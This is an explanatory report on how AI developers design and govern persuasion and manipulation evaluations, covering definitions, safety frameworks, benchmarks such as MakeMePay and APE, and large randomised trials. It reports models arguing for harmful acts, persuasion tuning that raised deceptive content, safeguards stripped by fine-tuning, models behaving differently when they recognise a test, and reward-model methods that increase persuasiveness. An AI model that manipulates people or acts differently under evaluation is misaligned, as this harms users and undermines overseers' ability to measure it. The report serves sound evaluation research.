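# Persuasion and manipulation evaluations at frontier AI developers: how they are designed and whether they should continue

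## What persuasion, manipulation and a test of them are

Developers use persuasion and manipulation evaluations to test whether an AI model can change what people believe or do, and whether it does this by underhand means. They disagree about whether these tests belong among their checks for the most severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. The companies used different terms, and neither "persuasion" nor "manipulation" has a single settled meaning.

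### The terms

In the broad sense, persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions by communication, whatever the means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way, for any influence on a belief or action that the target could at least in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by misrepresenting information or by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, such as the habit of weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

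In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the societal effects of AI at Oxford, defines persuasion narrowly, as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Simon treats manipulation as separate from persuasion because it skips that step, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as part of persuasion. When a study reports that a model "persuaded" people, readers need to know which sense the researchers mean, because in the broad sense the model may have manipulated them.

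Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a man who plays on his sister's guilt to borrow money may say nothing untrue. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it works through threats or force that leave the person no real choice. El-Sayed and colleagues add that coercion is overt, while manipulation tends to be covert. But their list of manipulative strategies also includes threats, so the two categories overlap.

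Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional, which makes the concept hard to apply to a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions for AI outputs depend instead on whether a text is likely to convince someone and how, so no one has to settle whether the model intended to.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a doctor tells a heavy smoker, truthfully and in detail, how people with lungs like his tend to die. She has not deceived him, but she has appealed to fear, and fearmongering is on the list of manipulative strategies. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that good deliberation includes relevant emotion, and a smoker who feels no fear at such a prognosis has arguably not understood it. They borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby between influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, and influence that counters it, by stirring an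 emotion the person notices but which works against his considered judgement. If the smoker's fear matches the danger and leaves him free to ask about treatments or go home and think, the doctor has persuaded him rationally. If she piles on detail in the minute after a bad scan so that he signs a form before asking about alternatives, she has manipulated him, even though the facts are still true.

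Suppose a financial adviser recommends a fund and gives accurate reasons for it, but doesn't mention her commission. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes transparent goals in its definition of rational persuasion. Many philosophers also regard covertness as a mark of manipulation, although El-Sayed and colleagues note that Klenk disputes this with counterexamples. A client who knew about the commission might discount the advice or seek a second opinion, and the adviser's silence denies him that chance. On an account that requires transparency, she manipulates him, and if she lets him think she is impartial, she also deceives him.

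Akbulut and colleagues put a model in much the same position as the adviser in trials at Google DeepMind. They gave it a covert goal both when they told it to manipulate and when they did not. They then counted eight manipulative cues in its replies, among them appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. A hidden goal is not one of the eight, so a reply can contain none of the cues even when the model does exactly what the adviser does.

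The last case is a chatbot that answers a question about a proposed tax with only true statements, all supporting one side. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion, as a way of altering the setting in which someone chooses. Barristers and writers of campaign leaflets also select facts, but they don't mislead anybody by doing so, because the audience knows which side they are on. The chatbot manipulates if its user takes the answer for a balanced one. That is hard to detect from a transcript because every statement is true and the fault is in what was left out. Akbulut and colleagues accounted for selection by having their control group read cards that also leaned to one side, so one-sidedness alone should not explain much of any difference between the groups.

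El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client about his body in the same session. In any test that sorts replies into manipulative and harmless ones, many replies will contain both rational persuasion and manipulation, as the coach's remarks do.

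### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation is useful even though it is blurred, because influence can cause harm in two separate ways. Manipulation can damage a person's autonomy or capacity to reason, which El-Sayed and colleagues call a *process harm*. Many philosophers hold that this is wrong in itself, though other considerations may sometimes outweigh the wrong. An *outcome harm* is any bad result of the changed belief or action.

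Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An AI system may rationally persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person may then develop an eating disorder, which is a bad outcome even though no one was manipulated. A model that uses an invented statistic to frighten a man into quitting smoking has wronged him by manipulating him, but may also have lengthened his life. If he dismisses the statistic, the attempt has no outcome, but it still counts as a process harm under the definition Akbulut and colleagues use.

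El-Sayed and colleagues recommend more work on the process of persuasion. Companies had mostly written rules about outcomes, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm, but outcomes depend heavily on the listener. Advice to count calories, for example, suits some people but endangers someone who is already underweight. People can more easily agree on what counts as manipulation. The researchers also argue that process harms tend to produce outcome harms, because people make worse choices when someone has bypassed their judgement. If this empirical claim held reliably, a developer could forecast harm before release by counting manipulative moves in transcripts, without recruiting participants.

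### Efficacy and propensity

Akbulut and colleagues defined a measurement for each of the two harms. *Efficacy*, the proxy for outcome harm, is how far a model's attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a stated baseline. No ethics board would let a study seriously harm its participants, so the researchers look for small acts instead, such as agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. They call the measure "persuasive" efficacy because a change may result as much from good arguments as from manipulative ones.

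*Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given instructions, and it stands in for process harm. (Some other tests count how often a model attempts to persuade at all.) King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind post about the same research, glosses it as how often the model "even tries" such tactics. Akbulut and colleagues compute it as a simple fraction:

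propensity = replies that contain at least one of the eight cues ÷ all replies under the same instructions

Their studies of public policy show how far the two can diverge. Participants discussed a policy with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that tried to win them to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on most of the measures, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. This null result does not prove that the two versions were equally effective, but it weakens the case that counting cues predicts who will change their mind.

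A model that argues well from facts can have high efficacy and a propensity near zero, while one that constantly scolds and threatens may have a very high propensity and convince nobody. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which anger sometimes provoked counter-argument while guilt made agreement easier. The figures also show that propensity depends on a model's instructions. The same Gemini produced both percentages, and only the instructions differed, so a propensity figure means little without them.

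### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it measures and what it does when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) matter most here. Both cover only a narrow band of dangers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss, and it leaves lesser harms to its other policies.

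A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the rules require safeguards. OpenAI has two for each category it tracks, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them in place during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

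Developers test at intervals, so a model could pass a threshold between tests. Google therefore sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each Critical Capability Level. When a model crosses it, the company looks more closely at how near the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include adjusting the alert threshold.

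These tests work only if they bring out what the model can do. A developer who asks an ordinary model to manipulate a stranger may get a refusal, which is evidence about the model's propensity to manipulate but not its ability. *Elicitation* means prompting, tuning or equipping the model so that it shows its full ability. For the categories in its framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because outsiders may later find ways to get more out of the model.

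A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. Google publishes a model card and, for Gemini 3 Pro, a separate report under its safety framework.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

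### What "stop testing" can mean

A developer that is said to have stopped testing for persuasion may have removed the threshold, stopped running the test or stopped publishing the result. These are separate decisions, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Once a developer removes the threshold, its framework no longer requires it to add safeguards or hold back a release, whatever its model scores. OpenAI removed its threshold in 2025, but wrote in the same document that it continues to study its models' persuasive capabilities and to investigate misuse such as influence operations. The claim that persuasion cannot cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, if correct, is a reason to remove a severe-harm threshold, but not a reason to avoid measuring how persuasive a model is.

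If the developer stops running the test, it no longer knows what the test would show. A developer can stop testing for a risk that it still officially lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. But OpenAI writes there that monitoring after release may address these risks better than model evaluations before release. In deciding whether to keep testing, the cost and quality of the tests matter, and so does whether monitoring would catch the same problems.

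The third decision is to stop publishing, so that only the developer knows the results. A company can stop without ever deciding to. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new rules, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier model. The framework itself ties that promise to capability evaluations in the tracked categories. Once OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, the promise no longer covered it, and OpenAI could choose whether to include persuasion results in a system card. Results can also be published late. Akbulut and colleagues released propensity results for Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026 to supplement its 2025 model card and safety report.

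## Benchmarks: rated arguments, simulated targets and counted attempts

In the cheapest persuasion tests, developers ask people to rate a model's arguments, have the model try to influence another language model that plays a person, or count how often it agrees to argue for something harmful. None of these tests tries to change a real person's mind. Each is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that a developer can rerun on every new model. OpenAI reported results from several of them in 2024 and early 2025, while its framework for severe risks still included persuasion.

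### Rated arguments

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), researchers had language models predict these awards and told them that a delta requires either a total shift or a substantial adjustment of the poster's original stance.

OpenAI built a test, also called ChangeMyView, from the forum's material. It gives the model a post and asks for a reply that would change the poster's mind. Raters then judge how persuasive the model's replies are compared with replies that people wrote on the forum. OpenAI expresses the result as a percentile:

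percentile = 100 × the chance that a randomly drawn model reply beats a randomly drawn human reply

A model at the 82nd percentile therefore beats the human reply in 82 of 100 such pairs. A model at the 50th percentile does about as well as forum users do against each other.

The percentile measures how often the model wins, but not by how much. Suppose every human reply would move the poster by one point on a 0–100 scale of agreement, every model reply would move him by two, and raters could always tell which was better. The model would win every pair and score 100, even though it barely moved anyone. If human and model replies all moved the poster by twenty points, the model would score about 50. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising percentile whether the model is producing larger shifts in attitude.

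The raters also aren't the people the replies were meant to persuade. A rater who already disagrees with the poster may admire a reply that would only annoy the poster. A delta is better evidence because it comes from the poster, but to collect deltas a developer would have to put its model's replies on the live forum. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) points out that an undisclosed persuasion study other researchers ran there raised severe ethical concerns. The paper also notes that third-party ratings leave out personalisation, because the model can't fit its argument to the person it is talking to. The test may therefore understate how persuasive a chatbot can be in conversation.

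The human baseline may push the score the other way. It is a random sample of replies from unpaid forum users, some written with care and some in a hurry. A high percentile shows that a model writes better replies than a typical volunteer, but not how it compares with a campaign strategist or a practised fraudster, who matter more for estimating severe harm. A model may also have been trained on the forum, including the threads in the test.

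### Simulated targets

In MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, a second language model plays the person to be persuaded. OpenAI published the code for both games in 2023. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie adapted both games and seven other automated tests in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), and ran all nine on the same fifteen models.

In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to talk the simulated target into donating money. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each model 250 tries of up to ten rounds. Each round is one message from the model and one reply from the target. The target marks a donation with a tag in its reply, and where necessary another language model extracts the amount from the text. The score is the mean donation per try, from 0 to 100 dollars.

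A mean doesn't show which strategy a model used. A model that asks for $2 and gets it every time scores 2, while one that fails nine times out of ten but takes the full $100 the other time scores 10. If the researchers counted successful attempts instead, the first model would score 100% and the second 10%. The more important score depends on the fraud a developer is worried about, since a scammer who can contact a million people may be content with $2 from each.

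In MakeMeSay, the model has to get the target to say a codeword without the target noticing that this is the aim. If the codeword is "lemon", the model might ask how the target likes to cook fish. The model wins if the target uses the codeword and a judge, also a language model, rules that the target hadn't noticed the aim. Dementaviciute and colleagues used 50 codewords and took the share of games won as the score.

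MakeMeSay tests covert influence, which is close to the core of manipulation, but the target gives up nothing by saying a word like "lemon" and needn't change any belief. MakeMePay resembles a real fraud more closely, but its target loses nothing by giving away imaginary money. Kowal and colleagues object that such games assume language models are good stand-ins for human thinking, which many researchers dispute, and that the scenarios are narrow and artificial. Work on better stand-ins continues, for example in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026).

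### Tuning a model to please a simulated audience

Simulated targets can also be used to train models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to study how tuning a model to win customers, votes or attention affects its honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who each chose between two messages.

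El and Zou tuned the models in two ways. The first was to train them further on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second did the same but also trained them to predict what the audience members thought of each message. They then used GPT-4o to check messages from before and after the tuning for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content.

El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% comes from contests between sales pitches, in which nobody bought anything. One tuned version of Llama won 56.3% of its contests against the untuned model, 6.3 points more than a tie. The 14.0% comes from the other tuned version, which won 55.9%. Its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. For the version that won 56.3%, the relative rise was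 only 5.7%.

The effect was much larger when El and Zou tuned Qwen on social media posts with the second method. The tuned model won 57.5% of its contests, and disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more contests after tuning and spread less disinformation. In sales pitches, one tuned version of Qwen misled more often but won almost no extra sales. The study supports the claim that tuning for persuasion can make a model less honest, but not that each gain in persuasion reduces honesty by a fixed amount.

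El and Zou also compared their simulated buyers with people, which helps in judging simulated targets generally. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the tuned Llama's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, while the simulated buyers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini predicted human preferences well in this case. But the check covered only one model and one task, choosing between two advertisements. It doesn't show whether a simulated target would give up its savings or change its politics as readily as a person would.

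### Counted attempts

Kowal and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, avoided the problem of the gullible target by measuring how often a model tries to persuade rather than how often it succeeds. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) counts as an attempt any content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They argue that a failed attempt still matters because the same message might persuade a more vulnerable reader, or a few people among millions.

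APE has 600 topics, a hundred in each of six categories:

- benign facts
- benign opinions, such as whether cake is better than pie
- controversial political and social claims
- conspiracy theories
- undermining human control of AI
- "non-controversially harmful" acts, such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking

For each topic, the researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. The conversation normally lasts three rounds. A separate grading model, also GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the whole conversation but classifies only the tested model's latest message, as an attempt or not. Another tool picks out refusals. The main comparison uses the first round:

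attempt rate = first replies that the grader labels as attempts ÷ all first replies

In the 2025 results, every model attempted persuasion on all the benign topics, and most also attempted it on controversial claims and conspiracies. The models differed most on the harmful acts. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training was much less effective at stopping it from persuading people to commit harmful acts than at stopping it from helping with them.

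*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) ran APE on newer models and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's had improved and Google's had become worse. The table gives attempt rates on the harmful acts.

| Developer | Tested in 2025 | Retest in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
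| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: almost every request |

The improvement looks smaller when the newer flagships are compared with other models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet already refused nearly all the harmful topics, so the flagships caught up with cautious models that their developers had released earlier. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracies and undermining human control, up from a rate that Kowal and colleagues put at about zero. However, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had already refused some requests of both kinds in 2025.

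Gemini 3 Pro's result depends heavily on its reasoning setting. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics with reasoning set to low, and on about 25% with reasoning set to high. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about zero whatever the reasoning setting. The original prompt described the exchange as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When Kowal and colleagues removed those two sentences, Gemini's rate was 75%.

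APE instructs the model to persuade, so it measures obedience more than initiative. This suits the case of a recruiter or propagandist who uses a chatbot as a tool. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a model that builds a user's trust over time and then steers them towards a goal of its own. A determined person could also raise the attempt rate. Across five groups of harmful acts, GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 48% to 91% of topics. After the researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to strip out its safeguards, the rate was at least 93% in every group.

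### Whether the scores measure persuasion

Recent advice on testing models repeatedly raises *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recommends that developers define the phenomenon, then measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon".

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) applies the same concern to safety claims. The company writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be, rather than specific capabilities. By that definition, APE is a safety evaluation, while ChangeMyView, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are capability tests.

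The difference matters most when a model refuses. In APE, a refusal to argue for torture counts as a good result. In MakeMePay, a refusal to play the con artist gives researchers no evidence of how well the model can con anyone, but they still have to score it. Dementaviciute and colleagues score it as zero. Suppose one model refuses in 210 of 250 attempts and takes 50 dollars in each of the other 40, for a mean of 8 dollars. Another never refuses and takes 10 dollars on average. The second model ranks higher, although the first takes five times as much when it plays along.

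Dementaviciute and colleagues found little agreement in how their nine tests ranked fifteen models. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average across the eight tests that gave reliable results was 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 Anthropic model, came first on two and last on another. Without refusals, the average correlation would still be only about 0.33. Most refusals were on the manipulative tasks, which the more capable models often refused.

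The type of task seems to explain more of the disagreement. Tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, and most of them also tracked the models' general capability. Tests of manipulation did not agree with those tests or with each other. The paper calls this pattern indicative, since it compares only eight tests. The pattern fits an earlier study it cites, in which six models' manipulation rankings barely correlated across simulated settings. A model that is good at extracting donations may be poor at planting a codeword, so a developer who reports either result as the model's "persuasiveness" overstates what the test measured.

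A developer can remove much of the refusal problem by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does for the categories in its framework. The score then better reflects the model's ability, but is less informative about the product people use. Dementaviciute and colleagues calculate scores both ways, counting refusals as zeros to describe the model as deployed and excluding them to describe the model when it complies. Most of the academic studies whose tests they adapted didn't mention refusals. Reporting both scores would take a developer almost no extra work.

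Refusal rates can also mislead. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail a person in crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. APE does some of this by including benign topics, which would reveal a model that refused to argue for cake over pie. It also separates refusals from replies that make no attempt to persuade. Qwen3-32B, for example, often answered harmful prompts without refusing or arguing for the act, which a count of refusals alone would have missed.

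Automated graders add their own errors. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that AI judges may favour long answers or models from their own developer, and may pass a harmful reply because it includes a warning. It advises checking them against human experts. To check the APE grader, Kowal and colleagues had three researchers label a sample of messages. The grader matched their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% on the harmful acts. These figures exclude plain refusals, which are easy to label and would have raised the agreement rates. Kowal and colleagues also had five models grade the same conversations, and the resulting estimates of GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful acts ranged from 56% to 65%. GPT-4o was one of the five and gave 64%, so it wasn't noticeably lenient towards its own messages.

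That much error is tolerable when one model scores 59% and another near zero, but not when two models are five points apart. When the researchers asked the grader to rate how strongly a message tried to persuade, on a scale of 100, its ratings were hardly better than chance and clustered at certain values, such as 85. APE therefore records only whether an attempt occurred.

Graders that judge arguments have a better record than simulated people who report a change of mind. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite their own earlier review, which found that automated scores of arguments agreed strongly with human judgements, while automated measures of changed beliefs or behaviour had mixed agreement. So a language model could probably take over much of the raters' work in a test like ChangeMyView, though the test would still measure only how persuasive a reply looks. Dementaviciute and colleagues'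 version of MakeMePay hardly needs a grader, because a donation is easy to detect, but its use of a simulated target is much harder to justify.

Results can also depend on how much of the conversation is scored. Anthropic recommends simulated users who respond to what the model says, like APE's, and it fails a model that gives an inappropriate reply at any point in the conversation. APE's main figures cover only the first reply, so a model that refuses at first and gives in on the third round would look safe in those figures but fail under Anthropic's rule. Kowal and colleagues found that, over longer conversations, attempts usually became rarer as the discussion drifted off topic. But the average can fall even while some refusals turn into attempts, so it doesn't show how often models give in after first refusing.

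### What benchmarks do well

APE takes about ten minutes to run through a developer's online service, or half an hour on a single graphics processor if researchers run the model themselves. It needs no human participants or ethics board, and it covers topics on which trying to persuade real people would be irresponsible. Because the prompts and grading rules stay the same, a second laboratory can repeat the test, and a developer can run it on every release, including updates too minor to justify a trial with people.

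OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using fixed tests this way for other kinds of misbehaviour, tracking results across generations of models to catch known faults that return. The main difficulty it reports is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one study, some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated their faults. But the models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. If the same is true of persuasion benchmarks, they are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave after release. A model that recognises MakeMePay's imaginary donor as a test might play the con artist more or less freely than it would with a real donor.

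By repeating their test on successive versions of Gemini Pro from the preceding year, Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI found that the rate of attempted persuasion on harmful topics rose and fell between releases, with no overall trend towards refusal. A result from one version therefore did not reliably predict the next. Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable version, refused least. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, attempted persuasion much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although in the previous generation the Flash models had been less safe than the Pro models.

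## Randomised trials of how far a conversation moves people

Researchers who want to know whether a model can change real people's minds run randomised trials. They randomly assign people to talk to the model or not, then compare the two groups. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, so if they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference. A trial needs far more people than a benchmark, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers compare the model with.

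### One trial from start to finish

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials with 76,977 UK adults. Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the trials between December 2024 and May 2025. All three used much the same procedure.

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They passed a short writing test, read a consent form saying they might talk to an AI model, and gave basic details about themselves. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one political issue and measured their prior attitude to it with three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked people to explain their view in their own words.

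Next came random assignment. Some participants had no persuasive conversation. Most others talked with one of 19 models, which had instructions to win them over to a fixed position. In two of the trials, a further group only read a short persuasive text. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone answered the same three attitude questions again. The estimate is a subtraction:

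effect = average final attitude after a persuasive conversation − average final attitude in the control group

The control group matters because some people answer differently the second time, even if they heard no argument. Suppose both groups start at 45, the people who talked to the model finish at 56, and the control group finishes at 47. The first group rose by 11 points, but the effect is 9, because the control group also rose by 2.

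Participants who leave partway through can bias the comparison. If a model annoys the people most opposed to its position so much that they quit, the group will seem easier to persuade than it was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a final attitude, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

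A change on a scale may also mean little if the person does not act on it. Someone might move a slider out of politeness after ten minutes with a courteous chatbot. Some trials therefore also measure behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to charity. They cite earlier research in which a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, so neither measure can replace the other.

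Researchers may contact participants later to repeat the questions, as the 2025 team did a month after its first trial. They also debrief participants by explaining what the study was for. Debriefing matters more than usual in persuasion trials because the models make false claims that need correcting. It also slightly complicates the follow-up, since debriefed participants aren't quite in the position of people who had the same conversation in ordinary life.

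### What the model is compared with

A nine-point effect can answer several different questions, depending on the baseline.

When the control group receives no persuasive message, the trial measures how far a conversation moves people who would otherwise have heard no arguments. Researchers still choose what the control group does instead. In the 2026 trials, it chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Because both groups spent time with a chatbot, the comparison isolates the effect of the arguments.

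Comparing a conversation with static text shows how much the conversation adds. In the 2025 trials, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. Of the roughly 10 points that a conversation moved people, then, about 3 are relevant to concerns about chatbots in particular, rather than AI-written propaganda in general. Even those 3 points may not all come from the back-and-forth, because the conversations also took longer and contained more text. Google DeepMind's one-sided cards, mentioned earlier, are also a static-text baseline.

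Researchers use a human baseline to test whether a model could replace a person. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary people who had a financial incentive to persuade, and found the model more persuasive. Ordinary people are a low bar for a campaign that already employs professionals, because the model's uplift there is the gap between the model and the campaign's best staff. For a lone activist with no staff, the uplift is nearly all of the model's persuasive effect. Even a model that only matches professionals could matter a great deal, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

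The last baseline is an earlier model. A developer deciding whether a new release needs new safeguards may care most about this comparison, since the old model is already in public use. It is usually the hardest to make well because the difference is likely to be small.

### How many people a trial needs

The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

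people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The standard deviation measures how much people's final attitudes vary.

Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for prior attitudes. Most of the spread in final attitudes exists before anyone talks to a model, because some people start out strongly for a policy and others strongly against it. Adjusting for each person's starting point removes much of that spread. If the correlation between prior and final attitudes is *r*, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for prior attitudes for this reason.

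The figures below are illustrative and assume a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8, which leaves 36% of the original number.

| Difference to detect | People per group, unadjusted | People per group, adjusted for prior attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | about 120 | about 44 |
| 3 points | about 1,090 | about 390 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 | about 3,530 |

Detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as many people. On these assumptions, a developer could show that a model with a 9-point effect persuades people at all with fewer than a hundred participants in total. Showing that the model is one point more persuasive than its predecessor would take more than seven thousand.

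Real differences between models can be about that small. In the 2025 trials, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.51, a gap of 1.25. Under the same illustrative assumptions, a trial would need about 2,260 people per model to detect that gap, so one with a few hundred per model would probably miss it.

A small trial that finds no difference is also weak evidence that two models are equally persuasive. With 390 people per group and an estimate of zero, the true difference could still be about two points in either direction. If each release is one point more persuasive than the last, and a developer uses trials of this size to compare each release only with the previous one, it may see no significant difference three times in a row, even though the third release is three points above the starting point. Comparing every release with the same earlier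 model would make the total increase easier to detect.

If 19 canvassers hold 975 conversations, researchers learn a lot about those 19 people but much less about canvassers in general. The 2026 analysis therefore allowed for differences in skill between individual persuaders. The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, the most that its budget, its timetable and the number of people available on Prolific allowed. Under the assumptions above, that is enough to detect a difference of about 1.9 points.

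### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants, enough to compare the effects of several factors. They varied the models' scale, training and instructions, and the information the models had about each participant.

To isolate the effect of scale, meaning the computing power used in a model's initial training, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same further training for conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion. Among models that companies had further trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, although both were probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by 3.50 points in a direct comparison.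 The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the gain presumably came from changes OpenAI made after initial training. Pooling all the models, the researchers predicted a gain of only 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

A developer therefore can't safely predict a model's persuasiveness from its size. An update under the same product name may change persuasiveness more than the next generation of hardware would, even if nobody meant to make the model more persuasive.

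The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion. The other method used a *reward model*, a second model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

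The reward model added 2.32 points on average to the two open models in the test. It raised Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

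This result means that the conversations researchers collect to measure persuasion can also be used to increase it. AISI doesn't let researchers share transcripts with third parties, partly for this reason, and the 2026 team released only 24 examples.

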